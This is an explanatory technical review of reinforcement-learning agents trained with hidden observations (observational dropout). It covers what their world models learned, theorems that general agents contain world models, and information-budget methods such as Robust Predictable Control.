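Researchers sometimes hide observations during training even though the finished agent will see everything. Islam and Huber did this with a world model from the same family as Dreamer, a widely used agent that learns a compact internal state and predicts how it will change. Like Hu's driving model, theirs makes a prior and a posterior estimate of each new state. If the model always sees complete images, it can rely on the posterior and never learn a good prior.

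They therefore blanked out random pixels during training, with a different share visible at each step, and gave the model a map of which pixels were missing. During testing, they showed it complete images and chose actions by simulating their consequences in the model. In three of four tasks, it did better than a model trained on complete images. In cart-pole, the two performed almost equally well, perhaps because the pole could already swing out of the camera's view.

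Training with an average of 50% of pixels visible worked better than training with 20% or 80%. Islam and Huber conclude that variety matters more than any particular level of visibility. But the 50% setting also varied more from step to step than the other two, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of the visibility level. A fixed share of 50% might have worked just as well.

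*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* used milder sensor masking. At each step, the training program hides some number of camera views, from none to all but one. The navigation tasks have three overlapping cameras, so each camera is visible 67% of the time. The final scores held up, which is unsurprising because the agent always has at least one view.

Hiding more observations can destabilise training. *RoboDreamer* (2026), a system for humanoid walking, switches to a teacher-student method before masking observations, because extreme sensory noise often makes reinforcement learning diverge. The student learns to keep walking through blind intervals. The system also treats future moments as masked observations, which lets it plan several actions at once.

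Other robots have gaps in their observations that nobody introduced on purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026), a robot learning to score goals often loses sight of the ball. Its world model updates its belief from the camera when the ball is visible and from its own prediction otherwise. The researchers end an episode if the ball stays out of sight for too long, so the robot gets no practice with the longest gaps.

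### Why rates from different papers cannot be ranked

It would be tempting to line up these results and conclude that a cart-pole agent at p = 10% is more robust than an Atari agent at p = 50%. But the percentages measure different things:

| Work | What is hidden | What the agent gets instead | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman and colleagues | Whole frames | The world model's output | Training and test |
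| Hausknecht and Stone | Whole screens | An obscured screen | Training, test or both |
| Yotsufuji and colleagues | Whole frames | The previous frame and a count of missed frames | Training and test |
| Islam and Huber | Some pixels in each frame | Blank pixels and a map of them | Training only |
| Jiang and colleagues | Whole cameras, from a chosen moment onwards | Nothing, or a predicted view | Test, with or without practice in training |

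The studies' visibility figures are not directly comparable. At 50% visibility, Hausknecht and Stone's agent is blind on half of its steps, while Islam and Huber's model usually sees part of every image. Gap lengths also differ, since independent random drops produce mostly short gaps, while a failed camera in Jiang and colleagues' tests never recovers. Even with a shared scale, it would be hard to define failure consistently, because a car that makes occasional errors and a pole that falls half the time are not equally bad.

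Comparisons are safer within one study. Jiang and colleagues time each camera failure relative to the policy's own normal speed, and count only scenes that the policy can solve with every camera working. Even then, the ranking of policies can depend on which cameras fail. When the wrist camera failed 30% of the way through pick-and-place tasks, the original GR00T N1.5 kept 16.3% of its successes and π0.5 kept 5.9%. When the third-person cameras failed at the same point, GR00T N1.5 kept 16.5% and π0.5 kept 23.9%.

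## What did the models learned under observational dropout contain?

An agent that keeps its pole up at p = 10% may have a good model of the pole or a policy that copes well with poor information, and its score doesn't show which. Freeman and colleagues therefore inspected the world models directly, with one test in cart-pole, one in the grid world and two in car racing. They mostly found models that were accurate about some things the task required but got others wrong or omitted them.

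### Training a new policy inside the cart-pole model

In cart-pole, Freeman and colleagues replaced the real environment with the learned world model. A new policy chose a push, the model output the next five numbers, and the policy chose another push, with no peeks at the real environment. They then ran this policy in the real task and averaged its score over 100 attempts. They repeated the experiment with ten world models trained at each of 12 peek probabilities between 1% and 90%.

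World models trained at p = 3–5% were the most useful. A score above about 300 means the new policy swings the pole up and balances it for a short time. Below that, the policy usually spins the pole continuously or drives the cart off the screen.

| World model that the new policy trained in | Score in the real task |
|---|---|
| Best one from observational dropout | 593 ± 24 |
| Trained to predict the next observation, 1,200 hidden units | 430 ± 15 |
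| Trained to predict the next observation, 120 hidden units | 274 ± 122 |

This is good evidence that some of the models captured how the pole moves. The new policy had never trained alongside the world model, so joint training could not have produced a code that worked only between the two. In Togelius's earlier racing experiment, the evolved predictors stopped helping when the team paired them with a different controller. The best cart-pole models passed a similar test. Models trained with high peek probabilities usually failed it, so swinging up the pole can't be so easy that any model would do, as balancing often is.

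The comparison with predictive models is weaker because 593 is the score of the best of 120 models, while the other two scores are not the best of a similarly large group. Even if all 120 models were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, with a normal distribution, we would expect the best to score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Freeman and colleagues also write that their method's advantage disappears when the predictive model is ten times wider. They may have meant the advantage of their more typical models, since 430 is still well below 593.

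The winning model's size is also unclear, because the main text gives it 120 hidden units and the appendix gives it 30. If the appendix is right, it outperformed a model four times as wide, which would make the result more impressive.

Some of the gap could also come from differences in training data, and not from the choice between reward and prediction as a training signal. The predictive models learned from recordings of another agent, while the models from observational dropout had already run on their own outputs during training, as they had to in the test.

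A model that is good overall can still score low in this kind of test, because a new policy can exploit a single flaw. Ha and Schmidhuber, in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), trained a policy inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The policy learned to move in a way that stopped the model's monsters from firing. In the least random version of the model, it survived an average of 2,086 steps out of a possible 2,100. In the real game it lasted 193 steps, slightly fewer than a policy that moved at random. When they made the model more random, survival in the real game rose to 1,092 steps. The cart-pole world models add no randomness of their own, so a policy could exploit them in the same way.

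The models simulated the swing better than the balancing, and the original agent had relied on them most during the swing. In one model trained at p = 5%, the imaginary pole settled at a tilt. A policy trained in that model could still swing up the real pole, but could keep it up only for a while. In some other models, even the best policy could hold the imaginary pole up only briefly.

### Comparing the grid-world outputs with the next frame

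The grid world allows a more exact check because the correct prediction is usually simple. When the agent moves right, every apple and fire in its 5 × 5 view should shift one cell to the left. The leftmost column disappears and a new column appears on the right. An ideal predictor would get the 20 shifted cells correct and could only guess at the five new ones.

Freeman and colleagues took 1,000 random transitions for each action and correlated the world model's output in each cell with the cell's actual contents. Correlation is a sensible measure because only 30 of the 144 squares hold apples. A model that always output "no apple" would be right about 79% of the time, but its output would have no correlation with where the apples are.

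A typical convolutional model trained at p = 75% learned reliable predictions only for moving down and moving right. They report that it could not reliably predict even the result of standing still, which only required copying the current frame. The newly visible row or column was dark on the plots, meaning low correlation, as it would be for an ideal predictor.

Some plots had another dark cell next to the agent, where the model failed to predict that the agent would eat an apple. The small network that the model applies at every cell doesn't receive the agent's position as input, so it can't predict which apple is about to disappear.

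Freeman and colleagues say that two directions were enough for the task, but the plots don't show why. The policy may have mostly moved down and right, and so rarely needed predictions for the other two directions. It couldn't have moved only down and right for long, because it would reach the corner of the grid within 22 moves, and episodes last up to 100 steps. A record of the policy's moves while it was blind would have helped to settle this.

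A missing direction also limits how the model can be reused. A NeurIPS reviewer of Freeman and colleagues' paper asked whether a model learned while driving a track forwards would help an agent drive it backwards. A general predictor might, but a grid-world model that can predict only moves down and right would be little help to an agent that now has to go up and left. Another reviewer thought the correlation plots showed a model "only vaguely related to ground-truth prediction". That criticism seems too harsh for the two directions the model learned, but fair for the model as a whole.

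### Turning the car-racing model's output into pictures

The autoencoder that compresses each car-racing frame to 16 numbers also has a decoder, which turns such numbers back into an image. Freeman and colleagues used the decoder to draw the world model's outputs during gaps between observations, and placed the images beside the real frames the agent had missed.

In two example drives, a model trained at p = 10% tracked small movements of the car relative to the road and anticipated some upcoming turns. After many steps without a real frame, it also predicted a nonexistent turn, which disappeared at the next peek. The model tended to ignore the car's forward motion unless a turn, real or not, was in view.

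These pictures are easy to understand, but they cover only two drives. Because the model outputs a change, a model that always output zero would repeat the last real frame. On a straight road, that frame would look right for several steps, except for the lack of forward motion. The drawings of turns and sideways movements are therefore better evidence of learning than the drawings of straight road. Comparing the model's drawings with the repeated last frame would show how much the model adds.

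The decoder may also turn inaccurate numbers into a plausible piece of road, because it learned to draw frames of this game. The pictures can't show which information in the 16 numbers the policy acts on.

### Driving from ten hidden units

The second car-racing test examined the values inside the world model rather than its output. The model has one hidden layer of ten units, which it uses to compute its prediction. Freeman and colleagues froze the model and trained a new linear policy that received only the values of those ten units. A linear policy computes each control from a weighted sum of its inputs, so with three controls (steering, accelerator and brake) it has about 30 weights. It can do little processing of its own, so if it drives well, the ten values must already be in a form that is easy to use for driving.

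The experiment covered nine peek probabilities from 10% to 90%, with five independently trained models at each. The average score was highest at a peek probability of around 40%. Models trained with lower peek probabilities were more likely to have features that let the linear policy reach 800 points. The best of the 45 models scored 873 ± 71.

| Agent | What its policy receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
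| Ha and Schmidhuber, full agent | Compressed frame and the memory of a predictive network | 906 ± 21 |
| Best model from observational dropout | Ten hidden units | 873 ± 71 |
| Ha and Schmidhuber, frame only, one hidden layer in the policy | Compressed frame | 788 ± 141 |
| Ha and Schmidhuber, frame only, linear policy | Compressed frame | 632 ± 251 |

The paper's figure also includes a score of 903 ± 72 from Risi and Stanley's *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* (2019), incorrectly labeled as a baseline learned with a forward-predictive loss. Risi and Stanley used the same kind of network as Ha and Schmidhuber but evolved all of it for driving score alone. Their result supports the idea that an agent can learn to drive well without a prediction loss, so it isn't a benchmark for what prediction adds.

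With a score of 873, the hidden units did better than the compressed frame alone, and the linear policy needed far fewer weights than the 867 in Ha and Schmidhuber's full agent. This does not necessarily mean that the hidden units had learned a lot about driving, because Chang and Futagami (2019), in *Convolutional Reservoir Computing for World Models*, reached similar scores with untrained features. They passed each frame through a network with fixed random weights and trained only a linear policy on its 512 outputs. The policy scored 864 ± 79, and 901 ± 20 when they added a random network with memory.

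The 9-point difference between 873 and 864 is too small to be meaningful, since its standard error is about 11 points if the ± figures are standard deviations over 100 trials. A high driving score is therefore not enough to show that the features came from a learned world model.

Random features do not always work so well. In Risi and Stanley's setup, evolving only the final policy on top of random vision and memory networks was not enough to learn to drive. A linear policy also has much more to draw on with 512 random features than with ten. The obvious control would be ten hidden units with random weights, fed the same compressed frames.

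Without that control, the better evidence is how the average changed with the peek probability, p. Every model had ten hidden units and worked with the same compressed frames, so chance features alone would not produce a peak at a particular p. The peak's exact position is uncertain with five models at each setting, but its presence suggests that hiding observations changed what the models learned.

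### Why the models were incomplete

Freeman and colleagues noticed that the faults did little harm to the original agents. The cart-pole model made errors about balance that peeks could correct. The grid-world model lacked directions that its policy didn't need, and the racing model left out forward motion mainly when the road ahead was straight. The researchers speculated that agents could learn faster if their models covered only the important part of the world.

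We should expect this when reward is the only training signal. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, measured the effect in a more controlled setting. She built an environment with four slowly changing variables that a sufficient model would need to track, and displayed them in images with a much more prominent distractor. She then trained versions of DreamerV3, a successor to the Dreamer agent, to predict different targets from its internal state.

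A linear probe recovered only 10% of the variation in the four variables when the target was a single value, but 76.5% when the target contained all four. The model's state came to hold as many of the variables as there were independent targets, from one to four. A model trained on one number can therefore miss most of the variables even when the images contain them.

The result doesn't apply directly to observational dropout, because Vakalis used targets that were simple weighted sums of the variables. Reward in cart-pole depends on a whole sequence of actions and states, so mistakes about any of several facts can still lower the total reward. The successful cart-pole models had clearly captured more than one fact. But a total score doesn't guarantee that a model will include every fact a researcher might want to read.

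Researchers have found similar gaps between usefulness and realism in MuZero, a game-playing system whose model learns to predict future values instead of observations. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) reports that the model's imagined states usually drift away from the states it assigns to real observations. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), researchers added a training signal for reconstructing observations to see what the states represented, and found that the model learned better states in two board games than in three Atari games.

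### Why a middle range of peek probabilities works best

The world models were most useful or accurate when the probability of seeing a real observation was about 3–5% in cart-pole, 50% in the grid world and 40% in car racing. The same two pressures can explain all three results.

When the agent peeks often, the world model has little effect on its reward. At p = 90%, the model supplies only one in ten of the policy's inputs, and nine in ten of those immediately follow a real frame. A policy can treat them as occasional noise. Two candidate agents with very different world models might earn almost the same reward, so a search that selects on reward would do little to favor the better model.

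When the agent rarely peeks, the world model matters a lot but becomes hard to improve. At p = 1%, a generated frame has passed through the model 100 times, on average, since the last real one. A candidate with a slightly better model may drift almost as far from reality as one with a worse model, and both may fail, so reward is again a poor guide to which model is better.

The best range for the peek probability p is where mistakes in the model start to reduce reward but the agent can still do the task. In car racing, Freeman and colleagues found that the best models for the linear policy came from roughly the peek probability at which the original agents' driving began to get worse. They report the same pattern in cart-pole. This suggests choosing p by lowering it until performance starts to fall, then inspecting the models from around that point. Freeman and colleagues had no general method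 for finding the best value, and their conference poster lists this as an open problem.

### Similar reward, unreadable model

The most important negative result also came from the grid world, where Freeman and colleagues trained convolutional and fully connected world models with the same policy network and the same observations hidden. The convolutional models often learned predictions that a person could recognise on a correlation plot. The researchers called the fully connected models' plots "completely uninterpretable", although agents using these models earned almost as much reward.

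The layer sizes help to explain why. At each cell, the convolutional model receives five numbers for the cell and its four neighbours, and five more that indicate the action. It passes these through 100 hidden units to one output:

$$
(10 \times 100 + 100) + (100 \times 1 + 1) = 1{,}201 \text{ parameters.}
$$

The convolutional model uses the same 1,201 parameters for every cell, and for both apples and fires. To predict a move to the right, it has to learn only one rule, copying the value of the right-hand neighbour into each cell.

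The fully connected model receives all 50 numbers in the view (25 cells, each with one number for apples and one for fires) and the five for the action. It also has 100 hidden units, but 50 outputs:

$$
(55 \times 100 + 100) + (100 \times 50 + 50) = 10{,}650 \text{ parameters.}
$$

This design does not link one cell to the next, so the model has to learn separately where each of the 50 outputs should come from, for each of the five actions. Because only reward guides the search, it is much more likely to find some other output that helps the policy.

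In the fully connected model, a 1 in the "apple" position did not reliably mean that an apple was there, even though both models' outputs look readable because they have the format of a real observation. Observations were hidden in the same way for both models, so the difference in readability came from the architecture. The convolutional design builds in the assumption that the world works the same way everywhere and that nearby cells matter most, which the researchers knew in advance to be true of this grid.

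An unreadable plot could have two causes. The model may have encoded useful facts in a form that doesn't match the cells, or the policy may have learned to ignore the model and rely on peeks. Researchers could tell which by replacing the model's output with random frames. If reward fell, the policy must have been using the output. Freeman and colleagues did not do this, so their result shows that an agent can earn good reward even when its model is unreadable, but not what the unreadable models contained.

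### Could the policy and the model share a private code?

The NeurIPS reviewer who doubted the correlation plots also worried about policies that can tell real observations from generated ones. With such a policy, the world model could output any signal that the policy can use. The two together would then be an ordinary recurrent network, with the "generated observation" as its hidden state.

In the grid world, the world model could easily send the policy messages through its generated frames. No real square contains both an apple and a fire, so a frame that marked both in one cell would be recognizable as generated, and the policy could learn to read the rest of it by different rules. A frame has 50 binary numbers, and only three are needed to encode a choice among five actions. The world model could even compute the next action itself and write it in a corner of the frame.

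Freeman and colleagues accepted that this could happen. They answered mainly that most of their policies were small, with the exception of the fully connected grid-world models. They also suggested that the method could make a recurrent network's internal state easier to interpret. On this view, the world model and policy together act as an information bottleneck, because the world model passes on only some of the information it receives and the policy is too simple to do much decoding. They left this idea for later work.

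The grid-world policy, however, was large, with about 8,500 parameters compared with about 70 for the cart-pole policy. The convolutional models learned readable predictions alongside the same large policy, so a large policy doesn't always lead to a private code. To find out whether a small policy prevents one, researchers would need to train the fully connected model with policies of several sizes. The cart-pole and car-racing experiments used only small policies, so they don't provide this comparison either.

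A small policy also may not be enough, because if the world model has already computed the next action, even a tiny policy can read it from the model's output. But the same policy must also act on real frames, which makes this harder because a small network has little capacity for separate rules for the two kinds of input. That pressure should weaken as peeks become rarer, because the policy acts on real frames less often.

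The cart-pole transfer test is the best evidence against a private code between model and policy, at least in that task. A new policy trained only on generated observations then worked with real ones, so the generated values must have had roughly the same meaning as the real ones. The same test on the fully connected grid-world models would show whether their outputs had any meaning apart from their original policies.

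## Does an agent that must act with gaps have to learn a world model?

It depends on what the agent has to do. Freeman and colleagues showed that a policy designed for a badly wrong model of a pole can still balance the real one. But later theorems prove that an agent able to handle a wide range of goals must contain an accurate model, at least in the sense that someone could work out the model from the agent's choices.

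### Balancing a pole with the wrong model

In the easy version of cart-pole, where the pole only has to stay upright, two numbers describe it: its angle from upright, $\theta$, and the speed at which that angle is changing, $\dot\theta$. The policy pushes the cart with a force of $u_1\theta + u_2\dot\theta$, so designing the policy means choosing $u_1$ and $u_2$. For a pole about a metre long, and with suitable units for the force, the motion is

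$$
\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \dot\theta\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 10+u_1 & u_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \dot\theta\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The first row means only that the angle changes at speed $\dot\theta$. In the second row, the 10 comes from gravity, which tips the pole faster the further it leans. The pole returns to upright after a small nudge if the matrix has a negative trace (the sum of the top-left and bottom-right entries) and a positive determinant (the product of those two entries minus the product of the other two).

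Suppose a designer has never seen the real pole and uses a model whose second row is $(4+u_1,\ 1+u_2)$. This model underestimates the effect of gravity by more than half and includes a nonexistent force that speeds up the pole whenever it is moving. The designer finds values of $u_1$ and $u_2$ that stabilise the model, then tries them on the real pole.

| Policy | Wrong model | Real pole |
|---|---|---|
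| $u_1=-15$, $u_2=-4$ | Second row (−11, −3), trace −3, determinant 11: stable | Second row (−5, −4), trace −4, determinant 5: stable |
| $u_1=-6$, $u_2=-4$ | Second row (−2, −3), trace −3, determinant 2: stable | Second row (4, −4), trace −4, determinant −4: falls |

The first policy works on both. The second pushes hard enough to balance the model's pole but not the real one. In general, balancing the real pole requires $u_1$ below −10 and $u_2$ below 0, while balancing the model's pole requires only $u_1$ below −4 and $u_2$ below −1. Some other errors would be harmless. If the model's second row were $(20+u_1,\ 3+u_2)$, every policy that stabilised the model would also stabilise the real pole, because the pole would be harder to balance in the model than in reality.

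Freeman and colleagues drew all four entries of the matrix at random. They report that this strategy succeeds "with high probability". They give no figure, but the example still supports their point that one easy task constrains the model very little. No policy of the form $u_1\theta + u_2\dot\theta$ can swing the pole up, because the agent must first add energy and then remove it.

Unlike an agent acting with gaps, the policy in this example observes the real pole at every moment, and the designer needed the model only to choose $u_1$ and $u_2$. Suppose the pole starts at rest, leaning by 1°, and the policy uses −15 and −4. If the policy observes the pole continuously, the lean shrinks to 0.3° after one second. If it gets no observations for that second and acts on the wrong model's predictions, the model predicts that the pole will be almost upright, at −0.2°, but the real pole leans by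 5.7°. So a model can be good enough for designing a policy but too inaccurate to replace missing observations.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents competent at enough different goals must have an internal model of the world. For such agents, this refutes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that agents don't need internal models because the world is its own best model.

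The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and actions, where the rules never change and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same situation. It receives a goal as an input, so a researcher can give it a new goal and watch what it does.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine these into sequences and alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repair steps or find an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

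The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has to satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent:

$$
\Pr(\text{agent achieves the goal}) \ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi}\Pr(\text{policy }\pi\text{ achieves the goal})
$$

for every goal up to depth n. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible policy would succeed 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

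Let $P_{ss'}(a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Richens and colleagues prove that a researcher can calculate an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

$$
\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right| \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.
$$

The bound gets tighter as the agent becomes more competent (smaller δ) or can handle deeper goals (larger n). Making the goals about four times as deep halves the bound. Even an agent that performs far below the best agent must contain an accurate model if its regret bound holds for deep enough goals.

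### How to extract the model

The method works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes, and a researcher wants to find that number without touching the door. The researcher gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It succeeds if it turns left first and the door then opens at most r times in 20 pushes, or if it turns right first and the door then opens more than r times. The first turn doesn't affect the door and only commits the robot to one side of the bet.

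| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 76% | Right |
| 5 | 42% | 58% | Right |
| 6 | 61% | 39% | Left |
| 7 | 77% | 23% | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at r = 6, so the researcher estimates the probability as 6/20, or 30%. An agent with δ = 0.4 may choose the worse side when the two chances are close, as they are at r = 5 and r = 6. It could switch at 5, 6 or 7, which would give an estimate of 25%, 30% or 35%.

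The researcher needs only the robot's first turn for each goal, so the robot never has to push the door. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces a table of transition probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so no useful regret bound applied to them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Good average performance was therefore enough to recover a good approximation of the probabilities, at least in this small environment.

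The theorem has two important exceptions. First, an agent that only pursues immediate outcomes need not learn the probabilities. To make the door open on the next step, it only has to know which action is most likely to open it, and the same action could be best whether it works 30% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that no useful estimate of these probabilities can be recovered from such an agent's choices.

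Second, an agent may know very little about rare events. If an action causes a crash 1% of the time, the error bound for δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101 is 1.5 percentage points, so the extracted model could assign a crash zero probability. This limits how useful the method would be for safety, where rare events can matter most.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that see only part of the state. The extension to random choices requires δ below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its side of each bet always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet nothing about the door can be inferred from its choices.

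The error bounds are also looser. These are the largest possible errors for an event with a true probability of 30%:

| δ | Fixed choices, depth 101 | Fixed choices, depth 1,001 | Random choices, depth 101 | Random choices, depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.113 | 0.029 |
| 40% | 0.084 | 0.026 | 0.167 | 0.043 |
| 49% | 0.091 | 0.029 | 0.254 | 0.065 |
| 90% | 0.205 | 0.065 | No bound | No bound |

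The same bounds for random choices hold when the agent can't see the full state, even if every state looks identical to it. Cifuentes explains that the agent doesn't need to know where it is. After choosing its side of the bet, it can wander at random until it happens to have pushed the door 20 times, and it can win without finding out.

This result is therefore less relevant to hidden observations than its title suggests. It shows that the agent must know how the world changes, but not that it must track the current state. The result also requires goals that refer to the true state. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, since wandering at random would no longer be a good strategy.

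### What a gap forces an agent to remember

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies a case closer to that of an agent with gaps in its observations. Its agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Nayebi proves that even if the agent's regret is low only on average, it must remember the differences between histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

The two-box example shows why. Suppose one agent last glimpsed the object on the left and another last glimpsed it on the right, and each has since gone one step without looking. Both now observe nothing, but the next glimpse will indicate "left" with a probability of 64% for the first agent and 36% for the second. An agent that remembers the last glimpse can win a bet on the next one 64% of the time, which is the best possible rate. If its memory is the same in both cases, it can win at most 50% of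 the time on average, a relative shortfall of 22%. Any agent with lower regret than that must therefore remember something about the last glimpse.

This is the best support for the idea behind hiding observations, because it shows that good performance can require memory. But the agent only has to remember what the bets test. To win even-odds bets, it needs to know that "left" is more likely, but not that the probability is 64%. Nayebi gives an example of two environments where the probabilities differ but the best choice in every such bet is the same. To recover the probabilities, a researcher has to offer the agent a choice between betting on the glimpse and entering a lottery with known odds, then vary the lottery's odds until the agent switches.

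Even then, the researcher recovers predictions about observations but not necessarily the rules that govern the hidden state, because different rules can produce the same observations. Cifuentes's theorem allows those rules to be recovered because its goals depend on the true state.

### One goal or many

The pole example doesn't contradict these theorems, because the balancing policy has only one goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an optimal policy for a single reward reveals about its environment. For n states and m actions, the answer is exactly

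$$
n \log_2 m \ \text{bits},
$$

where n is now the number of states and not the depth of a goal. Their calculation covers policies that see the full state, have no memory and make no random choices. There are $m^n$ such policies. If someone starts with no idea how the environment works, each policy is equally likely to be the best one, so finding out which one is best provides $\log_2 m^n$ bits.

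An environment with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one in Richens and colleagues' tests, has up to 1,900 independent transition probabilities (20 × 5 × 19). An optimal policy for one reward provides about 46 bits of information about them in total, but recording only whether each probability was high or low would take 1,900 bits. Even an optimal policy for a single reward therefore leaves most of the environment undetermined.

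The agents that Freeman and colleagues trained with observational dropout also had only one goal each, so the theorems give no reason to expect them to learn complete models. It is unsurprising, then, that the grid-world model was missing some directions. To get a more complete model, researchers would probably need to train an agent on many goals as well as hide its observations.

### Are the goals too artificial?

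Harwood and colleagues object that the class of goals in the theorem "feels unnatural" and point out that succeeding at these goals is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. This criticism is reasonable, because asking an agent to bet on how often a door will open is close to asking it for the probability. That makes it less surprising that a good agent's bets reveal the probability.

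Richens and colleagues argue that sequences of subgoals resemble the instructions people give to AI systems, and that many other sets of tasks would probably support the same conclusion. The agent also doesn't need to be good at every possible goal, since the proof uses only a small subset of them.

Cifuentes simplifies the problem further by using goals with only two alternatives, such as getting the door to open once or having it stay shut several times in a row. For the sticky door, a perfect agent would choose "open once" (30%) over "stay shut four times" (24%), but "stay shut three times" (34%) over "open once". Those two choices place the door's probability of opening between about 28% and 32%.

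These goals are much simpler, but they are still bets on how often something happens. The theorem is most relevant to agents that have to weigh risky alternatives over long periods, and less relevant to an agent that can do many everyday tasks by following reliable routines.

### A model in the behaviour may be unreadable inside

Richens and colleagues titled the conference version of their paper *General agents need world models* (2025). They later changed "need" to "contain", which fits the result better because they prove only that the agent's policy determines a model of the environment. They make clear that this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

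It also doesn't show that anyone could find the model in the agent's activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs. The robot at the sticky door could store a list of 21 answers, one for each value of r from 0 to 20, with "turn right" for 0 to 5 and "turn left" for 6 to 20. A researcher could extract the probability of 30% from these answers even though 0.3 appears nowhere inside the robot. In a neural network, the same answers could depend on thousands of weights that also do other things.

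The extracted model is readable because the researcher supplies the format. The researcher asks only about states, actions and outcomes they already understand, so the answers fit into a labelled table. The method can't reveal whether the agent divides up the world differently. It also works only on agents that accept new goals, which rules out the agents from the observational dropout experiments.

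An agent's activations can sometimes reveal more about what it has learned than its behaviour does. Richens and colleagues note that an agent might know a lot about its environment but plan badly. Its choices would then give a poor estimate of the transition probabilities, but a probe of its activations might still recover them.

One of Nayebi's results separates relevance from readability more directly. Nayebi proves that if two agents have almost no regret on the same bets, and neither remembers more than those bets require, their memories must distinguish between the same histories. Each memory state in one agent then corresponds to exactly one in the other. But the two agents can represent those states in completely different ways, so a researcher who had learned to read one agent's memory would still need a translation to read the other's.

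## What changes when the agent has a limited budget for what it observes?

An agent with a limited budget learns to predict what it would otherwise have to observe, and to behave so that it needs to observe less. Researchers set the budget by capping how much information the agent receives or by subtracting a penalty from its reward for the information it uses. The agent can then learn which information is worth having, whereas random frame dropping gives it no choice about which observations it misses.

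### Paying for each bit

In *Robust Predictable Control*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) trained agents to earn as much reward as possible while using a limited number of bits per episode. Their example is a car's lane-keeping system, which may receive millions of bits from its camera but needs only a few to describe the car's position in its lane.

Their agent has three parts:

- The encoder, $\phi(z_t \mid s_t)$, turns the current observation $s_t$ into a representation $z_t$, usually a list of 50 numbers. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number and then draws the number at random, so it can make each one more or less precise.
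- The latent model, $m(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$, predicts the next representation from the current one and the action, without access to the next observation.
- The policy, $\pi(a_t \mid z_t)$, chooses an action from the representation alone.

Training looks for the agent that solves

$$
\max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[I(s_{1:\infty};\, z_{1:\infty})\big] \le C,
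$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the whole sequence of observations and the whole sequence of representations, and $C$ is the budget in bits per episode. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

Mutual information is hard to calculate, so Eysenbach and his co-authors limit a quantity that is always at least as large. They build it into the reward as an information cost:

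$$
\tilde r = r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\big[\log \phi(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1}) - \log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big].
$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per bit. The training program raises $\lambda$ when the agent is over budget and lowers it when the agent is under. The first logarithm is the penalty for the new representation, which grows as the encoder makes the representation more precise. The second is a reduction in that penalty, which grows with the probability that the latent model gave to the representation.

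The budget covers only new information. If the agent could already predict the next representation from the last one and its own action, the observation adds almost no information and uses almost none of the budget. Earlier information bottlenecks for agents compared each observation separately with a fixed distribution, called a prior, so the same fact counted in full at every step.

Suppose the representation is a single number that stands for the gap to the car ahead. The encoder and the prior are both Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same standard deviation, and their means are $d$ standard deviations apart. The average cost is then

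$$
\frac{d^2}{2\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.
$$

| Where the prior is centred | Distance $d$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| At a fixed value | 2 | 2.9 bits |
| At a rough prediction | 1 | 0.72 bits |
| At a good prediction | 0.5 | 0.18 bits |
| At a perfect prediction | 0 | 0 bits |

The good prediction saves the agent about 2.7 bits. With a budget of 0.3 bits per observation, the agent could track the gap at every step using the good prediction, but only about once every ten steps using the fixed prior.

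The encoder receives only the current observation, so the agent doesn't have to carry anything forward while observations keep arriving. During that time, the latent model affects only the agent's penalty. If an observation is missing, the policy acts on the model's prediction instead of the encoder's output. In observational dropout, by contrast, the agent depends on its model's output throughout training.

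### What the agent gains and loses

Eysenbach and colleagues compared their method with other information bottlenecks on six simulated control tasks, two of them from images. In Walker, where a two-legged robot has to walk, their agent got a return of 3,562 with 0.3 bits per observation. A bottleneck with a recurrent network got 1,978, and two with fixed priors got around 530. The recurrent agent could in principle have learned the same strategy, but the researchers suggest that it was harder to train, so part of its gap with their agent may come from training difficulty rather than from the value of prediction.

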